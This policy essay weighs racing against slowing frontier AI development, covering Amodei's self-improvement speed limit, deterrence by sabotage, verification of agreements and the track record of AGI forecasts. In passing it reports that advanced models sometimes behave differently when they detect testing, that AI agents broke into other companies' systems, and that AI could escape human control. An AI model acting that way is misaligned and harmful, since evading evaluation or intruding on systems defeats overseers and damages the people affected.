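Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman and Musk said the same day that they agreed with Amodei, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Hassabis did too, and noted that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. President Trump responded that whoever wins AI wins, and China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony".

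### A speed limit for AI research

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention. Under the last principle, pacing the frontier, he favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

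The speed limit is the most original of these. When a company develops a significantly more capable model, Amodei would bar it from using that model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. He would not ban all use of AI in research, which would be impractical because AI companies have used it for years for small jobs such as writing code that filters data.

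Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

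The six-week delay may be substantial for Anthropic's competitive position, but Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime. His estimates come from a forecasting model that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use to study AI progress. He estimated that a 14-day wait after every new AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the former by about two months and the latter by about three and a half to five months.

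Lifland stresses that the last two figures are very uncertain. They also generously assume that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, five months is less than half of the shorter period Amodei hoped to gain. The rest would have to come from the longer waits his law would allow or from blocking a model altogether.

Lifland wants a much bigger slowdown. He thinks learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

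### What Amodei kept

In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are very great, and he said he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also still supports strict controls on chip exports to China. In September he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In November he supported three bills to tighten the controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He has held this position since at least early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close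 to American models at lower cost and he argued that its success made export controls more important.

Export controls and pacing are compatible if the purpose of a lead is to provide extra time. Export controls lengthen the lead, and pacing uses some of it for safety. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024. Amodei's view of when to start using the lead has changed much more than his view of why the United States needs one.

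The United States may not have much of a lead to give up. If only American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days with each new model, the resulting delay, as Lifland estimates it, could use up most of the lead that Anthropic estimated in May. A longer slowdown would require either controls that widened the lead considerably or China's agreement to slow down as well, and the controls give China a reason to refuse.

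Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI so powerful that a lead in it outweighs industry, energy and alliances. Amodei would answer that the slowdown is meant to ensure that control. But then the value of the lead depends on whether safety research succeeds in the time the lead provides.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

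In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate it through AI. It might start by secretly corrupting the training of the rival's models, then launch open cyberattacks on the power supply or data centres, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Fear of sabotage would therefore deter both sides from making the attempt. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they thought would alarm China and invite sabotage.

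Threatening to sabotage a rival's AGI project is an attractive form of deterrence because it requires neither a treaty nor trust. But it is harder to carry out than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must therefore notice the attempt in time, have the means to stop it, and be willing to risk a war over it.

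*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall in 2026, gives reasons to doubt all of this. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

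The threat would thus be most credible when it might already be too late. Amodei says self-improvement has begun to some degree across the industry. If so, there may be no clear moment when a government can tell that its rival has started to bid for dominance.

The threat could also cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, and think it particularly plausible if states can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind. Such officials might also gamble that a rival was bluffing about sabotage.

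### The case for cooperation

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung prefer cooperation. Besides the risk of losing a race, they identify two dangers that would threaten both sides no matter who was ahead.

One risk of a race to AGI is war. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and planes, so both sides might believe they would win. A race would also increase the tension over Taiwan, where many AI chips are made.

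The other risk is that people lose control of AI. A race would shorten the time for work on alignment, draw money and researchers away from it, and make companies and governments more secretive. Developers can't rely on tests alone to find misalignment, because advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, it would not matter which country had built it.

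Rendall and colleagues are also sceptical that the United States would use a lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan requires a government that would stop when it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment. This objection concerns only one administration, but that administration will probably be in office if AGI arrives by 2029.

They doubt that states can restrict superintelligence forever, since better algorithms will eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. They propose a modest first step, joint research on safety. Even if talks on limits failed, this research could make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it. Their argument depends less than Amodei's on when AGI arrives, because joint research would be worth doing even if AGI were twenty years away, and would then have longer to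 produce results.

### Checking compliance

An agreement to slow down is of little use if the parties can't tell whether the others are keeping it. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed, and named the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis argued that the company had still understated how hard control would be.

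How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. Large data centres are difficult to hide because of their size and electricity use, and only a few companies make the best chips, so a government could track many of them. It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. Amodei's waiting period would be especially difficult to check from outside, because an inspector would have to know whether researchers were using a finished model to help design the next one. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. That would give inspectors a quantity to measure, though they would still need to distinguish research from other uses.

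Amodei's solution is embedded evaluators, who could see how employees use a model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties, while METR can't punish anyone. This was a good criticism in September, but in November Amodei proposed making the evaluators compulsory and letting the government block dangerous models, which would answer much of it within the United States.

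Placing inspectors inside AI laboratories would not help much with China, which is unlikely to admit foreigners. The United States would probably refuse too, if only because inspectors could steal secrets. An international agreement would therefore have to focus on chips and data centres. Rendall and colleagues are right that such an agreement would become less reliable as algorithms improved, but it might not need to last long. If its purpose was to gain a few years for safety research, it would have to work only as long as the most advanced AI needed enormous data centres.

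It is harder to answer Aschenbrenner's objection that a few months of cheating could be decisive. If he is right, inspectors would have to discover violations within weeks, though slower and less intrusive inspections could be enough if a lead of months is less valuable than he thinks. The people who most fear a sudden breakthrough therefore have the least reason to trust an agreement, even though they would gain the most from one.

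### Whether there is time for a treaty

An agreement on AI could come too late, judging by the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, the talks resumed in 1985, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. If talks on AI began now and took the same six years, governments would sign in December 2032, but the leaders of the main American companies expect AGI between 2027 and 2029.

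The treaty that banned most nuclear tests took almost five years to negotiate, from October 1958 to August 1963. For nearly all of that time, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on the inspections needed to detect underground tests. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, the three countries left underground tests out and settled the rest in less than two weeks.

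Governments can agree quickly when they want to and choose limits they can verify. Given this record, a narrow agreement on AI by 2029 is possible, but a comprehensive one looks unlikely. The United States and China have already taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. Smith argues that China will have to become properly frightened of AI before it cooperates. Waiting for a crisis to cause that fear would be dangerous, because the first serious one could be the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

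A slowdown could provide time for negotiations, but the measures Amodei proposes for the United States would gain months, and the missile treaty took years to negotiate. This is why Lifland wants to pause first and negotiate afterwards. That order makes more sense for a long negotiation, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead before China had promised anything. If AGI arrives later than the executives predict, there will be more time for a treaty and less need for a pause now.

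### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics noted that the company calling for a slowdown was the one in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought Amodei might be perfectly sincere but was not concerned enough to delay the sale. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post written in June, had similarly argued that a company earning billions of dollars would go on earning them while its competitors stood still. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

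Self-interest doesn't fully explain the support for a slowdown. By Karpf's account, Altman and Musk trailed Anthropic, so they would have had reason to resist a rule that kept them behind. Researchers at Google and Meta signed the July statement. Anthropic also gave up at least six weeks without any promise that its competitors would do the same. But Karpf's conclusion that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself holds whether or not Amodei is sincere, and it is a reason for governments to set the rules, as Amodei now also wants.

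The effect of a slowdown on the balance between countries depends on which of them slow down. Leavy (2026) titled his article on the September proposal *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. It would be a gift if the United States slowed down alone for long enough to lose its lead. If both countries slowed down equally, the lead would last longer, and China would have agreed to stay behind. According to Stan, the Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

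China might accept second place if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared the United States, or if it received something valuable in return. The most obvious offer is access to advanced chips, but Amodei opposes selling them to China.

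## The view that predicted dates are a poor basis for strategy

Supporters of a race and most supporters of a slowdown agree that AGI is probably only a few years away, but they disagree about what to do in that time. Other researchers think, for different reasons, that a government shouldn't build its strategy around a predicted date. Jeffrey Ding, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it, and takes much longer. Ding's argument would hold even if Amodei were exactly right about 2027. Critics of the industry distrust the dates because the companies that supply them profit from them. The RAND researchers who reviewed AGI forecasts take the dates more seriously, but want governments to prepare for a range of them.

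### The countries that use a technology best

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. As Sarma and colleagues summarize it, past technological revolutions favoured the country whose institutions could spread a new technology across the economy, whether or not that country had pioneered it. A general-purpose technology such as electricity can raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after thousands of companies have learned to use it and reorganized their work. That process depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

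One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. If power had gone to the country that dominated the newest science-based industries, Germany should have gained the most, because its chemists led the world and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Britain pioneered many of the machine tools that cut metal parts precisely, but American factories used them more widely. Gun makers used them to make interchangeable parts, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted the method. Colleges that Congress endowed with federal land from 1862 trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could adapt the machines to new products. By 1913 the American economy was larger than those of Britain and Germany combined.

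The spread of machine tools can explain only part of this. The United States also had more people and far more land than either rival, and its economy was already about as large as Britain's in 1870. But the case shows that a country can lead in a celebrated new science and still fall behind. The shift took more than forty years. If AI spreads at anything like that pace, a country that builds AGI in 2027 will have gained little by 2030, and a rival that builds it a year later will have plenty of time to overtake it. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario for 2028, something similar happens much faster, and China gains power by adopting slightly worse models more quickly.

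Aschenbrenner and others who expect rapid change reply that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could do the work of adoption itself. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI might learn how a company works, find out what was holding up its own use and fix it. Nobody can test this yet, because it concerns systems much better than today's. Aschenbrenner's example of the 1991 Gulf War, though, fits Ding's argument rather well. American forces had spent years buying and training with the tanks and guided weapons that defeated Iraq, so the war is much stronger evidence for the value of a lead in equipment that an army already uses than for the value of a lead in a laboratory.

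### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how organizations adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people and institutions will absorb at their own speed. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor. They contrast their view with the habit of treating AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent and act on its own.

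Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in areas where mistakes can kill people, use lags decades behind invention, for good reasons. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which didn't help doctors who had not yet noticed the infection. Hospitals discover such faults only by trying a system in practice, and they would still need to do that with a more capable model.

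Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still hold that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves.

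Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, which they expect superintelligence to remove. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and so concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They would ask, for instance, how to make clinical trials faster and more efficient if AI designs new drugs faster than doctors can test them.

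Much of the argument for racing belongs in the same part of Kapoor and colleagues' chart as much of the argument for pausing, because both depend on what happens inside a few AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, no country will keep a long lead by developing such models first, and governments will have to protect themselves against models they can't keep out of other people's hands. They therefore want governments to spend more on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Stronger defences would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2045.

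### Forecasts that serve their makers

A government that accepts all of Ding's argument might still want to know when AGI will arrive, but the people who know the technology best have a financial interest in the answer. Barfield noted in 2025 that predictions of early AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and energy. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper from the same year, cites several researchers who question the motives and incentives behind claims about AGI.

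*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed version of this criticism. Ordinary technology hype raises expectations briefly and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilization at some indefinite future date. Nobody can check that promise now, so the excitement can last much longer.

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, the promise of AGI is effective because it is vague. A drug such as insulin has a narrow purpose, and everyone can see if it fails. AGI is supposed to do everything, so it attracts many kinds of investor, and its promoters can change the promise when one version disappoints. They make the future machine seem real through scenarios, metaphors and prototypes, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions". Investors who fear missing out supply money, which makes the promise look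 more credible. The promise is also politically useful, because if AGI will change everything soon, existing regulation looks obsolete and the heads of AI companies look like the natural people to guide humanity through the change.

This account fits Altman's "few thousand days" and Musk's prediction that money will stop being relevant "at some point" better than it fits Amodei's forecasts. A prediction for 2026 or 2027 is a risky form of hype because people can soon check it, unless its maker can keep moving the date without losing investors. The argument is also about how the promises benefit the people who make them, which doesn't show that the promises are false. Most promoters of electricity stood to profit from it too. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that nobody has yet shown AGI to be technically feasible. If it proves feasible soon, much of the spending that looks like speculation will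 have been sensible.

The criticism does give governments a reason not to treat the companies' spending as independent evidence for their predictions. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together investing more than $300 billion a year. The companies that invest the most are often the ones that predict the earliest dates. They may also be spending to keep a competitor from building AGI first, whatever they believe about the date. Anthropic has had another reason to keep investors' confidence since it sold shares to the public in November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity and now worth $1 trillion.

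Executives can reply that ordinary salesmen don't warn customers that the product might kill them. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch. Barfield reported that Kersting told AFP the companies in effect say "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", and so make everyone dependent on them. Warnings alone can't show whether an executive is sincere, because a cynical one could use the same words. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic's six-week training delay and the resignation of a researcher who thought the companies were gambling with people's lives are hard to explain as marketing, although neither shows that the predicted dates are right.

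### What Anthropic's staff believe

If the predictions were only a message for investors, we might expect the people who build the systems to doubt them. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. Pollsters reached 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees that August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), which also gives the averages and growth rates below.

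| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
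| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that the median answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth rates come from putting people's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The United States has grown as fast as the staff figure only while mobilizing for the Second World War. The public's figure is about twice the usual rate, so ordinary Americans also expect a great deal from AI.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, and in both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups differed mainly over how much better AI would get and how much time it would save. The survey therefore counts against the idea that executives predict rapid progress while their employees privately disbelieve them. It is imperfect evidence of private opinion, because the company asked the questions and published the answers a month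 before its share sale, and its employees benefit if investors are optimistic.

Sincere people can also share a bias. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told AFP that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies using them. The 91% figure may therefore partly reflect who applies to work at Anthropic. Staff also have more experience with the best tools, which could make them better judges, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a trial by the research group METR with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

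The answers support Amodei's dates less strongly than the headline figure suggests. His "country of geniuses" could do anything a remote worker can do, so an employee who expected it by 2028 should presumably expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of most jobs at Anthropic by 2030. Only "over half" of the staff expect that of their own job, so a large minority may expect the "country of geniuses" later than 2028, or expect less capable AI than Amodei describes.

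### Planning for a range of dates

Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought the forecasts warranted some planning. If there were a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030, he said, people would put some time into preparing for it. Sarma and colleagues have turned this idea into detailed advice. They consider specific predicted dates a weak signal, and think officials should ask how to prepare for several possible futures instead of trying to decide which date is right. Military planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it could happen and would matter enormously.

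Sarma and colleagues separate policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Governments need technical experts, the ability to test AI systems and places to discuss them with other countries whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, and governments should wait to see what happens to jobs only if it isn't. Officials who choose policies that depend on the date should say which date they are assuming and revisit the choice as evidence comes in.

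When to act also depends on the issue. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so security officials should respond to demonstrated abilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments should support research steadily, because laboratories and skilled people take years to develop. Help for workers can wait until there are signs of displacement, but legislatures need to set up the programmes beforehand.

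Sarma and colleagues also consider the common argument that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. They think it has some merit but could justify almost any amount of spending, since a large enough disaster can outweigh any cost. Early rules could also entrench the biggest companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They therefore prefer measures that would be useful in most scenarios.

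Anthropic's economists take a similar approach. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of their scenarios in which AI has about as much effect as the internet did, with gradual gains, and another in which it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own. The company's interactive model, *What will our economic future look like?*, shows readers what their own expectations imply for 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. In the most extreme scenarios, society as a whole is much richer but knowledge workers suffer. Anthropic would have given the White House more useful advice in March 2025 if it had sent a range like this along with its single forecast.

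Planning for a range of dates reduces the number of decisions that depend on the date, but those that remain include some of the most important, such as whether to race or to pause. For these, officials still need some idea of how likely an early date is, and they need to know what difference their choice would make. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance is of little use to an official unless the forecaster also says how a given policy would change that chance. They would ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different diplomatic strategy.

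### When to think again

Sarma and colleagues propose that officials reconsider their longer timelines if AI systems show that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first may be close. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The length of task that AI models could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A project of two working weeks, or 80 hours, is sixteen times as long, so reaching it would take four more doublings, or until April 2028 at the old pace. Recent progress has been faster. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that one engineer supervising Claude had moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another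 programming language in 11 days. A person would have needed far longer than a few weeks. But it isn't clear whether this should count, because an engineer supervised the work and translating a working program is easier to check than writing a new one.

Measuring how much of AI research is automated is even harder. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. This is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to hand over, so the automated share of all research could be much lower. The companies hold the best data and don't have to release it. A government that used this measure as a trigger to avoid relying on executives' predictions would therefore still depend on their companies for the data.

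Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these signs as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Once a system crosses a threshold, officials argue about what the threshold means. The warning is realistic, but it leaves the plan with a weakness, because a government that can always reinterpret the evidence may never act on it. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

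### What 2026 has changed

Sceptics have had to concede most on what AI can do. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, among the tasks on which leading models remained well below experts. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to the test's makers, ARC Prize. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the best scores rose from 37% in January to 74% in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Gains this large make it hard to argue that progress has stalled, even though high scores can reflect practice on a particular kind of test.

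METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down also looks out of date. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. By August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

Kapoor and colleagues now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to study it, but they think most tests of it use tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first experiment, AI agents carried out research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is a fair test of the kind of work that full self-improvement would require, but one experiment can't show how long AI will remain weak at it.

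Their claim about slow economic effects has held up better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this slow start. Believers in rapid change can reply that it doesn't prove the eventual effect will be small, since electricity also took decades to show up in productivity figures.

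Anthropic, which has probably reorganized around AI as thoroughly as any company, shows signs of the same obstacle. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what its agents can achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees have begun building tools to keep track of it. Other companies will presumably meet this problem later and with less enthusiasm. The limit could loosen if people trusted AI to check AI, but the break-in at Hugging Face gives them some reason for distrust.

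The diffusion argument is weakest where only a few people need to use the technology. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems before the wider economy had adopted them, and a laboratory could use AI to improve AI while most offices barely changed. Supporters of a race expect hacking and AI-driven AI research to make a small lead decisive. If they are right, governments would get little or no warning from productivity statistics.

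## How accurate the executives' predictions have been

How much weight an official should give a forecast of AGI in 2027 depends partly on how well the same people have predicted AI before. Their AGI forecasts can't show this yet, because most of the dates haven't arrived and Altman's "few thousand days" has no definite end. Amodei's explicit odds can't be proved wrong for years. He gave a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, so he could have judged the odds correctly even if none appears in 2027 or 2028, and his 90% forecast runs to 2036.

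Musk gave the clearest AGI date that has passed. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview, he defined AGI as smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). That meant AGI by the end of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest. Jessica Taylor, who grades public predictions about AI every year, called a similar statement by Musk "mostly false", but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge (*2025 in AI predictions*).

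In 2025 Musk said that AI "smarter than any human at anything" might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. But that same month Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its new model had matched or beaten human professionals on only 41% of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. An AI that does worse than freelancers on most projects isn't smarter than every human in the sense Musk seems to have meant, though his deadline doesn't pass until the end of December.

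Narrower claims are more useful because they fall due sooner and other people can check them.

### Ninety percent of the code

Critics have most closely examined a prediction that Amodei made at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He thought that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that within a year it "may" be writing essentially all of it. Programmers would still specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. In a photo caption, Fortune dropped the "may" and reported that AI would be writing all code within a year (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*).

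Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported after six months that the prediction had not come true, though the exact share of code written by AI across the industry would be extremely hard to measure. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

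*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests a more charitable reading, in which Amodei meant only his own company. Redwood used public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that, seven months after the prediction, AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic staff merged into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included single-use scripts, but most people wouldn't count those.

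Amodei did not concede that his prediction was wrong. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff repeated the figure, Amodei said that it applied to many teams, but "not uniformly". These statements troubled Redwood Research more than the original error did. It advised trusting Anthropic's precise written figures more than Amodei's offhand ones, especially when he benefits from sounding right.

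The prediction looked better by the twelve-month mark. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). John Gruber had saved Amodei's remark for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he wrote that AI might well be producing 90% or more of all new lines of code, and that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". Neither Cherny nor Gruber offered a measurement. In June, when Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, it put the AI-written share of its own code at more than 80%. This is hard to reconcile with Cherny's figure unless the two measure different things. AI may therefore have taken longer than a year to reach 90% even at Anthropic.

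The share of code is also a poor measure of progress. Patel pointed out to Amodei in February 2026 that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, in a sense already write all software. Amodei agreed that 90% was "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. Redwood had guessed that an AI writing 90% of the code would less than double an engineer's output. In February, Amodei himself estimated a speed-up of 15 to 20%.

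Redwood also worked out how much the miss should count against Amodei. It read "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for a later date. A rival who had put 70% on a later date would have given twice as much probability to what happened. Statisticians call that difference one bit, and it is about as much evidence of better judgment as calling one coin toss correctly. Redwood's author expected to have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit.

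Amodei made a stronger claim about software in January 2026, telling the Davos audience that AI might do most or all of an engineer's work within six to twelve months. Kahn reported this as a prediction that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. A few weeks later Amodei told Patel that end-to-end coding would arrive in "one or two years". The deadline is therefore January 2027 according to his Davos remarks, or February 2028 according to the Patel interview.

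### OpenAI's research intern

Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI announced on time that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an assistant as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

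Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. Much of the evidence concerns how heavily the company uses its agents. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work staff hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

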